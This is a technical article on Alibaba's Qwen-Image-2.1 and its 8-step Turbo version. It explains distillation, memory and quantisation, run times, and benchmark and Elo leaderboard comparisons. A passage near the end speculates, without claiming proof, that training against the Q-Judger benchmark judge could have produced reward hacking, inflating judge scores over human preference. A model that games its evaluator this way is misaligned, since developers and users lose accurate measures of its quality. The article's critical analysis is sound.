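A user can run the ordinary 2.1 with 8 steps, but the picture will usually be worse. Each Euler step moves in a straight line, so it strays from the curved path between noise and picture. The error grows roughly in proportion to the step size, so 8 equal steps produce about five times the error of 40.

Step distillation trains a student model to denoise in longer steps, using the original many-step model as its teacher. Some methods train the student to follow the teacher's denoising path in larger jumps. For 2.0, the Qwen team used Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD), which compares the images that the student and teacher tend to produce. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the team chose DMD because it trains stably and had already worked on several kinds of image model, whereas researchers had tested most alternatives only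 on ImageNet categories.

DMD uses three networks: the student, the teacher, and an auxiliary model that learns what the student's pictures look like. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The student, whose weights are $\theta$, turns random noise and a prompt $c$ into a clean latent $x_\theta$. This can be its finished picture or a direct guess at the finished picture from an intermediate step.
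2. The program mixes the latent with fresh noise $\xi$, giving $x_t = (1-t)\,x_\theta + t\,\xi$.
3. The teacher and the auxiliary model each estimate a score at $x_t$.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights according to the difference between the two scores.
5. The auxiliary model trains on the student's latest pictures by ordinary flow matching, so that it keeps up with the changes.

A score here is a direction, not a mark out of ten. It points towards latents that are more probable at that noise level. The teacher's score, $s_{\text{real}}$, points towards the kind of picture the teacher would make, and the auxiliary model's score, $s_{\text{fake}}$, towards the kind the student makes now. The gradient for the student is

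$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(s_{\text{fake}}-s_{\text{real}})\,\nabla_\theta x_\theta\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts, noise and values of $t$. Training moves against this gradient, so the student's pictures shift towards the teacher's and away from where they already crowd together.

Both networks predict velocities, but a velocity converts directly into a score:

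$$s = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v}{t}$$

Suppose one number in the latent is always 0.5 in the student's pictures and always 0.8 in the teacher's, and the program mixes in half noise, so $t=0.5$. If the mixture is 0.3, the auxiliary model estimates a noise value of 0.1 and a velocity of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The teacher estimates a noise value of −0.2 and a velocity of −1.0. The formula turns these velocities into scores of −0.2 for the auxiliary model and 0.4 for the teacher. Subtracting the teacher's score from the auxiliary model's gives −0.6, and moving the student's number in the opposite direction raises it above 0.5. Once the student also produces 0.8, the two scores are equal and the number stops changing.

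Without the subtraction, the teacher's score would push every picture towards the most probable one for its prompt, and all the red bicycles would look nearly the same. The fresh noise is needed because the teacher's score isn't useful for a clean latent unlike its training data. With enough noise, the student's bad pictures overlap with the teacher's good ones, and the score can then move the bad ones towards the good.

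DMD reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the direction DMD uses, this measure heavily penalises the student for making pictures that the teacher would almost never make, but penalises it less for leaving out kinds of picture that the teacher does make. A distilled model may therefore produce less varied pictures across seeds, even if each one looks good.

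DMD also avoids the blur that a single long jump would otherwise produce, because a blurry average is improbable under the teacher and the teacher's score points away from it. However, this gradient doesn't push the student to match the picture the teacher would have made from the same noise. So a user who finds a good composition with a distilled model can't count on getting it again from the 40-step model by reusing the seed.

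### What a distilled model loses

In the Qwen team's experiment, the distilled version of Qwen-Image-2.0 needed only 4 passes, while the original took 40 steps. The team calls the results visually comparable and offers a set of example pictures as evidence. The caption mentions portraits, landscapes and natural scenes but not text, although the team had named text rendering as one of the abilities that are hard to keep during distillation.

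The examples in the figure also can't isolate the effect of taking fewer steps. The 40-step pictures come from the version of 2.0 after reinforcement learning, but according to the text, the teacher was the version before it.

gen-ai.news describes Turbo's method only as step distillation. DMD would be an obvious choice, since Qwen had already used it on 2.0, and NVIDIA used a later version, DMD2, to make a four-step model from the first Qwen-Image. Qwen chose 8 steps for Turbo rather than 4, perhaps to keep more quality, or because long steps harm edits and transparent images more than other images.

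No published test shows how much worse Turbo is than 2.1, and gen-ai.news treats this as the question users will have to answer. Baidu's ERNIE-Image gives some idea of what to look for. Its Turbo version takes 8 steps instead of 50, and Baidu made it with DMD and reinforcement learning. *ERNIE-Image-Turbo*, the model's download page, gives results on GenEval, a test in which software checks whether pictures contain the requested objects:

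| GenEval category | ERNIE-Image, 50 steps | ERNIE-Image-Turbo, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two objects | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Counting | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| Colours | 0.928 | 0.920 |
| Position | 0.855 | 0.798 |
| Attributes of several objects | 0.793 | 0.730 |
| Overall | 0.886 | 0.867 |

Nearly all of the loss is in the two categories that require arranging things, position (putting one object to the left of another) and attributes (making the bicycle red and the car blue). GenEval uses 400 pictures for each, so Turbo failed on 23 more for position and 25 more for attributes. That would fit a model that has to settle on a layout in one or two long steps, but the reinforcement learning could also have shifted the scores. GenEval doesn't test small print or whether a face stays recognizable after an edit, which matter more for Qwen's model.

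### Adding up the memory

Turbo needs as much memory for its weights as 2.1 does, because both have the same number of them. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes. The encoder takes more than the generator:

| Part | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4-bit formats (about 5 bits in practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 7 billion | 14.0 GB | 7.0 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Qwen3-VL encoder, 8 billion | 16.0 GB | 8.0 GB | 5.0 GB |
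| VAE, if similar to 2.0's, at 16 bits | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 30.7 GB | 15.7 GB | 10.1 GB |

The real files may be slightly larger. The rounded sizes that NVIDIA lists for the parts of the first Qwen-Image add up to 27.1 billion parameters, which would take 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the 16-bit files take 57.7 gigabytes.

A 24 GB graphics card holds about 25.8 billion bytes, because manufacturers count memory in powers of two. This is 5 gigabytes less than all of Qwen-Image-2.1 needs at 16 bits, not counting working memory.

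The working memory for a pass is modest. With 16,384 tokens, one full set of vectors takes 134 megabytes, and the wide vectors in the feed-forward part take several times that. Storing all the attention shares at once, 268 million for each of 32 heads, would take 17 gigabytes, so modern attention software computes them in small blocks and discards them as it goes. The VAE's decoder can need more working memory than the generator at the end of decoding, when it works at full resolution. If it has 128 channels there, one set of them takes 1.1 gigabytes for a 2K square image, and the decoder needs several sets at once. Many programs can reduce this by decoding the image in overlapping tiles.

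When the graphics card is short of memory, offloading keeps some parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. The encoder finishes its work before the first denoising step, so the program can load it, compute the prompt's vectors, move it out and then load the generator. The card never has to hold more than about 16 gigabytes of weights at once. Loading the generator at 25 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds, a negligible delay for a picture that takes half a minute.

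On cards with less memory, the program can load the generator one layer at a time. Unsloth estimates that its FP8 copy can run on 6 GB this way. Each layer of that copy is about 0.22 GB, but the program has to transfer all 7.12 GB to the card in every pass. At the same speed, that takes 0.28 seconds per pass, or 11 seconds over 40 passes and 2.3 seconds over Turbo's 8. If the card computes slowly enough, the next layer arrives while the card is still processing the current one, so the transfer adds little time.

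### Eight bits and four

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the program divides the weights into blocks, gives each block a scale $s$, and replaces every weight $w$ with a whole number $q$ between −127 and 127:

$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.254, the scale is 0.002. A weight of 0.0513 becomes 26, which stands for 0.052, an error of 0.0007. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.036 and the same weight becomes 1, which stands for 0.036. The error is now 0.015, about twenty times as large.

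For this reason, formats labelled 4-bit usually keep some weights at higher precision. For its copies in GGUF, a file format for compressed models, Unsloth chose which layers to keep at higher precision by measuring how sensitive each one was to compression. The scales also take up space, which brings the average close to 5 bits per weight.

Unsloth also compared two 8-bit formats, INT8 and FP8. INT8 uses evenly spaced whole numbers, as in the example. FP8 uses floating-point numbers, which are closer together near zero than at large values.

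| Measure | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 7.26 GB | 7.12 GB |
| LPIPS, average | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| LPIPS, worst picture | 0.167 | 0.329 |
| SSIM, average | 0.936 | 0.899 |

LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical ones. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical ones. INT8 stays closer on both measures and takes up 2% more space, so Unsloth uses it by default. Both measure how much a picture changed, not how much worse it became. A bicycle that leans the other way could raise LPIPS even if the picture is just as good.

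Unsloth says 11 GB of graphics memory is enough for the GGUF copies and 24 GB for INT8 or FP8. The 11 GB figure agrees with the 10.1 gigabytes in the table above. The 24 GB figure is surprisingly high for a generator of 7 gigabytes, and Unsloth suggests starting at only 512×512 even with that much memory. The encoder probably stays at 16 bits, which would bring the total to 7.3 + 16 + 0.7 = 24 gigabytes and leave less than 2 for working memory. Compressing or offloading the encoder would free far more memory than choosing a smaller picture. Unsloth calls all its memory figures estimates rather than tested minimums.

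The Hugging Face user abenzerps also offers compressed copies of Turbo, in *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*. The formats are GGUF, FP8, MLX for Apple computers, and NVFP4, a 4-bit format for NVIDIA's recent cards. NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The generator would take about 3.9 gigabytes if all of it were stored this way.

### Times on actual hardware

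Martindale reports that 2.1 makes high-quality pictures in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020. The article's summary doesn't give the resolution, step count or precision. The article appeared before Turbo, so the time must be for the base model, and the program must have used offloading or compressed weights to run on a card of this size.

An RTX 3090 can do at most about 71 trillion operations per second in its usual 16-bit mode. Based on the operation counts, 40 passes at that rate would take 37 seconds for a 2K square with large tokens and 209 with small ones. A 1024×1024 picture would take 8 seconds with large tokens and 37 with small ones. Programs don't reach that rate in practice, so actual times would be longer. The figure of 30 seconds is therefore plausible for a 1024-pixel picture if 2.1 uses large tokens, or for a run with fewer steps or faster 8-bit arithmetic.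 A full-quality 2K picture would probably take longer on this card.

Compressing the weights doesn't necessarily make generation faster, as ByteShape's *Qwen Image 2512 Humming* points out. A chatbot reads all its weights from memory to produce a single token, so halving their size can nearly halve the time. An image generator uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once. On the RTX 3090, reading 14 gigabytes takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 4,096 tokens takes at least 930. Compression therefore speeds up image generation only if it lets the card use faster arithmetic or makes offloading unnecessary.

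Software can matter more. ByteShape's optimised version of Qwen-Image-2512, the older 20-billion-parameter model, is two to three times as fast as the same model run from a GGUF file. It takes about half a second per step on an RTX 5090, or 10 seconds for 20 steps. Each image token in that model passes through nearly as many weights as in 2.1, so if 2.1 ran as efficiently at the same picture size and guidance setting, 40 steps would take about 20 seconds on that card, and Turbo's 8 steps would take about 4 seconds.

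mlx-community's *Qwen-Image-Flash-8bit* is NVIDIA's four-step version of the first Qwen-Image, compressed to 28 gigabytes. On Apple hardware, its memory use peaked at 30.0 gigabytes for a 1024×1024 picture, about 2 gigabytes more than the model itself. If Qwen-Image-2.1 needed a similar amount of working memory, running all of it at 8 bits would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a 24 GB card without offloading.

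Unsloth lists 12 to 16 GB of ordinary memory as enough to run a 4-bit copy without a graphics card. The number of passes matters most on such a computer. A processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need 44 minutes to make a 1024×1024 picture in 40 passes if the tokens are small, and about 9 minutes with Turbo.

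## Quality and size compared with closed and larger models

Alibaba promoted Qwen-Image-2.1 as a small model that can beat closed ones. According to Martindale, its developers claim it beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on an internal benchmark. *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models in image generation* (gen-ai.news, 2026) repeats the broader claim that it matches or surpasses several closed models.

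In blind votes held outside Alibaba, people preferred Google's model to Qwen-Image-2.1, by a clear margin for generation and a small one for editing. But they preferred Qwen-Image-2.1 to quite a few other closed models, many of them from 2025.

### How large the competitors are

Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance don't appear to have published parameter counts for their current image models. It is plausible that most of these models have more than 7 billion parameters, but this is an inference.

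Prices give a weak clue to the size of closed models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists the price of 1,000 images at 1024×1024 pixels in its *Text to Image Leaderboard*. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 cost $210.70, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro $90 and Nano Banana 2 (which Alibaba calls Nano Banana 2.0) $67. Meta's Muse Image cost $10, less than the $15 for FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Muse Image may be small too, or Meta may be selling it cheaply to win customers.

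Open models allow a proper comparison. Aigazine gives the sizes of the FLUX.2 models from Black Forest Labs.

| Model | Parameters | Used for one image token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1, generator | 7 billion | about 7 billion |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 9 billion | at most 9 billion |
| First Qwen-Image, generator | 20 billion | 6.8 billion |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | at most 32 billion |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 80 billion | 13 billion |

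The last model, from Tencent, is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small network sends each token through only a few of them. The model has to store all 80 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Its weights therefore take up more than 11 times as much memory as those of 2.1's generator, but it does less than twice as much arithmetic per token.

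Even the factor of 11 somewhat overstates the size difference. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 takes in and produces both text and images, so its 80 billion parameters also serve as a condition encoder. It is about five times as large as Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder and generator combined, which have 15 billion parameters.

### How their designs differ

Most image editors are diffusion models, like Qwen's, but OpenAI's GPT Image family generates pictures token by token, according to LLM Stats' *Best AI Image Editor*. This is autoregressive generation, the method chatbots use for text. The model predicts each token $x_i$ from the prompt $c$ and the tokens it has already produced:

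$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c)$$

A diffusion model revises every part of the image at every step, so it can still move a bicycle slightly while working on a wall. A purely autoregressive model can't change a token once it has generated it, but it can generate both text and images the same way, which makes it easier to plan a picture in words first.

Some models combine the two methods. GLM-Image, the 16-billion-parameter model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), works in two stages. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, one stage determines the layout and the other fills in the details.

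Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 with reinforcement learning to reason about a request before generating an image. Qwen designed 2.0 with a separate prompt enhancer that does a similar job, but 2.1 can run without one.

Other services can base a picture on information from the web. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 does this through "web grounding", according to Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6*. If a user asks for a chart of last week's temperatures in Oslo, such a service can find the figures. A user of Qwen-Image-2.1 has to put them in the prompt, or the model will make them up.

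A closed service may also run several models under one name, such as one that rewrites the prompt and another that checks the picture, and outsiders usually can't tell. Comparing 2.1 with such a service means comparing one downloadable model with a whole product, so the result can't show which has the better generator.

### Qwen-Image-Bench

The claim about Nano Banana 2.0 most likely rests on Qwen-Image-Bench, Alibaba's benchmark for image generation. Li, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced it in *Qwen-Image-Bench* in May 2026, four months before the release of 2.1. One of them, Shengming Yin, also submitted the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* for publication.

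The test has 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Language models drafted the prompts, then professional artists removed the trivial or ambiguous ones and rewrote those that tested their target poorly. The prompts come from 17 fields in which people pay for pictures.

Li and colleagues divide quality into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
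| Quality | technical quality |
| Aesthetics | how good the picture looks |
| Alignment | agreement with the prompt |
| Real-world fidelity | physical, cultural and factual accuracy |
| Creative generation | originality, design work, visual storytelling |

The dimensions split into 23 abilities and then into 56 narrow criteria, each with written scoring rules. Li and colleagues added the last two dimensions, which contain half of the criteria, because good models now score almost the same on older tests of prompt following.

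A model called Q-Judger scores the pictures. Alibaba made it from its language model Qwen3.6-27B, using ratings by 80 people from art academies. At least three raters reviewed each picture, without knowing which model had made it. Q-Judger scores a picture on all the criteria, and a program combines the results into scores for the abilities and dimensions and an overall score.

Q-Judger's rankings agree with those of the human experts at a Spearman correlation of 0.92. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, this measure is

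$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. If the 0.92 refers to the ranking of these models, Q-Judger typically placed a model about two ranks away from where the experts did (the squared differences in rank add up to about 78, or 4.3 per model). That is good agreement, but not precise enough to settle the order of models with nearly equal scores.

In May, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first, with 64.7 out of 100 for Chinese prompts and 65.2 for English ones. Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro followed, less than a point apart, according to *Beyond Basic Generation*, a summary by Alibaba's own Tongyi Lab. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, the stronger paid version of 2.0, was fifth in both languages.

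According to the summary, Nano Banana 2.0 was strong in aesthetics and creative generation, GPT Image 1.5 in aesthetics and real-world fidelity, and Nano Banana Pro in quality and real-world fidelity. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro came close to the top four in creative generation. All 18 models were weak on physical logic, anatomy, animals, and objects that touch each other, with every score below 44.

To beat Nano Banana 2.0 on Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.1 would have to score higher than 2.0 Pro did. Neither Martindale's summary nor gen-ai.news gives 2.1's score, so the size of the claimed lead and the dimensions it comes from are unclear. The benchmark tests only generation, so a win would not show whether 2.1 is better at editing.

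### What an Elo rating means

Blind votes avoid the problem of a company testing its own model with its own judge. A voter sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and chooses the better one. For editing, both models also start from the same input picture.

A program turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, then

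$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

On Artificial Analysis' image generation leaderboard, Qwen-Image-2.1 has 1035 points and Nano Banana 2 has 1124. With that 89-point gap, Qwen-Image-2.1 should win about 37% of comparisons between the two, since $1/(1 + 10^{89/400}) \approx 0.37$. Two models with equal ratings would each win 50%, and a model with a 400-point lead would win about 91%.

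The ratings have margins of error of 10 points for 2.1 and 8 for Nano Banana 2. If these errors are independent, the true difference is an estimated 76 to 102 points, and 2.1's share of wins is about 36% to 39%.

The ratings also depend on who votes. Artificial Analysis says the ratings on its *Image Editing Leaderboard* come from a panel recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and from public votes cast before 1 January 2026. In June, it still described its image-generation ratings as based on votes by users of its website.

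HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 both had 1265 points in that June ranking. By September they had 1020 and 1105, which means that GPT Image 1.5 should now win 62% of comparisons between the two instead of half. The new panel may have different tastes from the old voters, or HiDream's first rating, from soon after its release, may have been inaccurate. Either way, June scores shouldn't be compared with September scores.

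### Where 2.1 stands on Artificial Analysis

In late September, 2.1 ranked 18th on both boards, with 1035 points for generation and 1074 for editing. It was 160 points behind the leader, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, in generation and 107 points behind it in editing. The gap was smaller in editing even though OpenAI recommends Sunburst for work where editing precision matters most (Willison, 2026).

This table converts the September ratings into the share of comparisons that 2.1 should win:

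| Closed rival | Released | 2.1 wins at generation | 2.1 wins at editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 28% | 35% |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | 37% | 45% |
| Muse Image | July 2026 | 39% | 44% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | July 2026 | 44% | 45% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | February 2026 | 54% | 52% |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 54% | 63% |
| Nano Banana, first version | August 2025 | 57% | 62% |

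So voters didn't confirm the win over Nano Banana 2, but the gap in editing is small. Someone who gives both models the same 20 edits should expect to prefer Qwen-Image-2.1's result nine times.

Martindale's headline also calls 2.1 competitive with image models from OpenAI and Meta. That is fair for OpenAI's 2025 model but generous for its latest, which beats 2.1 in almost three out of four image-generation comparisons. Meta's Muse Image beats 2.1 in about 60%.

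The broader claim, that 2.1 beats several closed models, holds up. Most of the Google and OpenAI models it beats date from 2025 or earlier, but it should also win 54% of editing comparisons with Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite, released in June 2026. It also beats recent models from smaller companies. For example, it should win 57% of generation comparisons with Recraft V4.1 Pro, which came out in May 2026 and costs $210 per 1,000 pictures, about as much as the leading model.

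The test conditions may have been slightly unfavourable to 2.1. Artificial Analysis lists no paid interface for it, so the company presumably ran the downloadable weights. Closed services can expand prompts automatically, but it is unclear whether anything did so for 2.1. The leader ran at its "max" setting, which costs 21 cents per picture.

### Compared with other Qwen models

Qwen-Image-2.1 should win 70% of image generation comparisons against the first Qwen-Image, which has 888 points and a generator about three times as large. It should win 71% of editing comparisons against the first Qwen-Image-Edit.

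The last 20-billion-parameter versions are harder to beat:

| Qwen model | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 1088 | 1076 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 1076 | 1054 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1035 | 1074 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, April version | 1029 | 1016 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, March version | 961 | 963 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 ("Max" on the board) | 998 | |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 ("Plus" on the board) | | 1022 |

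Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Qwen-Image-2512 at generation in 55% of comparisons and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 at editing in 57%. The improvements are modest, but Qwen-Image-2.1 has about a third as many parameters as either model and handles both tasks with one generator instead of two.

Artificial Analysis' voters rated the March version of 2.0 below the older specialists, by 37 points for generation and 59 for editing, although the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* cites extensive human evaluations in which 2.0 was substantially better than earlier Qwen models at both tasks. The March version may not have had all the training that the May report covers. Still, the step from 20 to 7 billion parameters seems to have reduced quality somewhat at first. 2.1 is the first 7-billion-parameter release on these leaderboards to recover that loss in both tasks, though the size of 2.0 Pro is uncertain.

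Alibaba has published the weights of 2.1 but not those of either version of 3.0. On these boards, 2.1 is level at editing with 3.0-Pro, Alibaba's best closed model, within the margin of error, and 20 points ahead of the ordinary 3.0. Both versions of 3.0 are clearly better at generation.

### Where 2.1 stands on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known public voting site for AI models. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro entered its image-generation leaderboard in ninth place on 23 April 2026 (LMArena, 2026). Qwen-Image-2.1 joined Arena's leaderboards on 22 September, two days after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

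On 16 November, Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model for editing a single image, with "90% of the frontier score". The frontier score is GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst's 1519 points. Allowing for rounding, Qwen-Image-2.1 has between 1360 and 1374 points, so it should win 29% to 30% of comparisons with Sunburst.

The 90% figure makes 2.1 sound much closer to the leader than it is, because Elo ratings have no natural zero and only the differences between them are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no win rate would change, but 2.1 would have 94% of the leader's score.

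Arena splits its votes on generated images by type of picture. In the Art category on 29 November, 2.1 was again the best open model, at 86% of the leader's 1422 points. That is about 1223 points, which implies a win rate of roughly 24% against the leader. It was outside the top 15 but must have ranked above MiniMax H3-Image, another open model, which was 25th. Nano Banana Pro was 23rd, so 2.1 was either ahead of it or just behind.

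Newer competitors had also arrived by then. The top 15 in the Art category included GPT Image 2.6, MAI-Image-2.7, Seedream 5.5 and Nano Banana 2.1, none of which were on Artificial Analysis' boards in September. Ranks go out of date quickly. At one point after MAI-Image-2.6 was released in August, Microsoft AI reported that it was first for editing and second for generation on Artificial Analysis. By late September it was third for editing and fifth for generation.

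On 16 November, the best open model on Arena's separate board for edits that combine several pictures was MiniMax H3-Image, in 11th place with 1367 points. Nano Banana 2 with web search on was just ahead, with 1372. Arena had either rated 2.1 lower or not rated it for this task. The changelog entry announcing 2.1 mentions only the boards for generation and image editing. Combining up to ten reference images is one of 2.1's main selling points, so MiniMax's model is also worth trying for anyone who needs this feature.

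### Larger and smaller open models

On Artificial Analysis' board for generation, none of the 17 models above 2.1 has open weights. The next open model after it, Ideogram 4.0 at its highest quality setting, is 24 points behind. The models with known sizes compare as follows:

| Open model | Parameters | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 7 billion | 1035 | 1074 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | 1000 | 1000 |
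| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | 80 billion, 13 billion active | 994 | 1065 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 9 billion | 941 | 1015 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 6 billion | 941 | not listed |
| GLM-Image | 16 billion | 889 | 781 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 4 billion | 861 | 948 |

The claim that a small model beats larger ones is correct here and easy to check. At generation, Qwen-Image-2.1 should win 55% of comparisons with FLUX.2 [dev] and 56% with HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct. At editing, it should win 60% against FLUX.2 [dev], but its 9-point lead over HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct is within the margin of error.

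But Qwen-Image-2.1 is also eight to ten months newer than FLUX.2 [dev] and HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct, which Artificial Analysis dates to November 2025 and January 2026. Better data and training methods since then could account for the whole difference. If Black Forest Labs or Tencent used the methods of September 2026 to train a model as large as its earlier one, the new model might well beat Qwen-Image-2.1.

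Comparing two FLUX.2 models reduces this problem, since one company released both within about two months. The 32-billion-parameter model is 59 points ahead of the 9-billion one at generation, so it should win 58% of comparisons, but it is 15 points behind at editing. A larger network may therefore help more with generating a picture than with editing one, where the input already contains most of the detail. The results for Qwen-Image-2.1 fit this pattern, because it comes closer to the best closed models at editing than at generation. Two models from one company are weak evidence, though, and they may also differ in their training.

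The boards also show roughly how much reasoning and extra software help. HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct scores 50 points higher than the plain HunyuanImage 3.0 at generation, equivalent to a 57% win rate, but its additional training changed more than its ability to reason. The "agentic" version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, which presumably plans or checks its pictures in several rounds, scores only 7 points higher than the ordinary version, which is within the margin of error.

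Among the compact models, 2.1 is well ahead. It should win 63% of generation comparisons against either Z-Image Turbo or FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Both are made for speed and need only a few denoising steps, whereas 2.1 takes 40. 2.1-Turbo would be a fairer match for them, but it came out after these rankings. Swift-Image, the 6-billion-parameter model most similar to 2.1, isn't on either board, so these votes can't show which is better.

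Other step-distilled models suggest that Turbo could stay close to 2.1 in votes:

| Model | Generation, many steps | Generation, few steps |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] and its Turbo version | 1000 | 998 |
| ERNIE-Image and its Turbo version | 913 | 923 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, base and distilled | 902 | 941 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image and its 4-step version | 986 | 971 |

ERNIE-Image's Turbo version did worse than the original on GenEval, the test in which software checks for the requested objects, but voters liked it at least as much. They may care more about how a picture looks than about whether objects are in the requested positions.

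GLM-Image is a stronger example of this. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, it outperformed open and closed competitors at drawing text, but it is 104th on the board for generation. Votes on mixed prompts are a poor measure of any one skill, so a designer can't judge from 2.1's rating whether it spells well on posters. The designer would need a test of lettering that includes 2.1.

### Why Alibaba's result and the votes differ

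Alibaba's earlier comparisons have a mixed record. When it launched Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026, it reported results from blind tests on its own voting platform. The model came third at generation, behind GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, and second at editing, according to The Decoder. On Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard for image generation, 19 models released before February rank above the March version of Qwen-Image-2.0. Alibaba's platform may have included few of those 19, but a reader of the announcement would have expected a much better model.

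Qwen-Image-Bench agreed better with outside voters. In May it ranked GPT Image 2 first, followed by Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, which scored close together, and then Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro. Among models released by the end of April, Artificial Analysis' voters put the same five models at the top, also with GPT Image 2 first and Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro fifth. The benchmark evidently didn't favour Alibaba's own model in that case.

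This makes the September claim harder to explain. Voters rate 2.1 and 2.0 Pro almost equally for image generation, at 1035 and 1029. If the internal benchmark is Qwen-Image-Bench, Qwen's models have moved from behind Nano Banana 2.0 to ahead of it on that benchmark, while their voter ratings have hardly changed.

One possible reason is that Qwen used the benchmark's judge, Q-Judger, or something like it, to train 2.1. Li and colleagues recommend Q-Judger as a "trustworthy optimization signal" for developing image models. Reward hacking could then have raised the judge's scores more than people's opinion of the pictures. Alibaba hasn't said that it trained 2.1 this way, and the pattern in the scores doesn't prove it.

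The prompts could also explain the difference. Half of the prompts in Qwen-Image-Bench are long and detailed, and half of the prompt versions are in Chinese, a language Qwen has emphasised since its first image model. Alibaba may also have run 2.1 with its prompt enhancer. Art-academy graduates who score pictures against written rules may value different things from paid volunteers who pick a favourite.

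Outsiders could test this cheaply, because Alibaba has released both the prompts and Q-Judger. They would generate the 1,000 pictures with 2.1 on their own hardware, which the research licence permits, and buy the same number from Nano Banana 2 for about $67. Q-Judger and artists who didn't know the source would then compare the pictures. If Q-Judger preferred 2.1 but the artists preferred Nano Banana 2, Q-Judger would be the likely cause of the difference between Alibaba's result and the voters'. If both preferred 2.1, Alibaba's claim would be right for this kind of prompt, and the difference would come from what the voters were shown or what they like.
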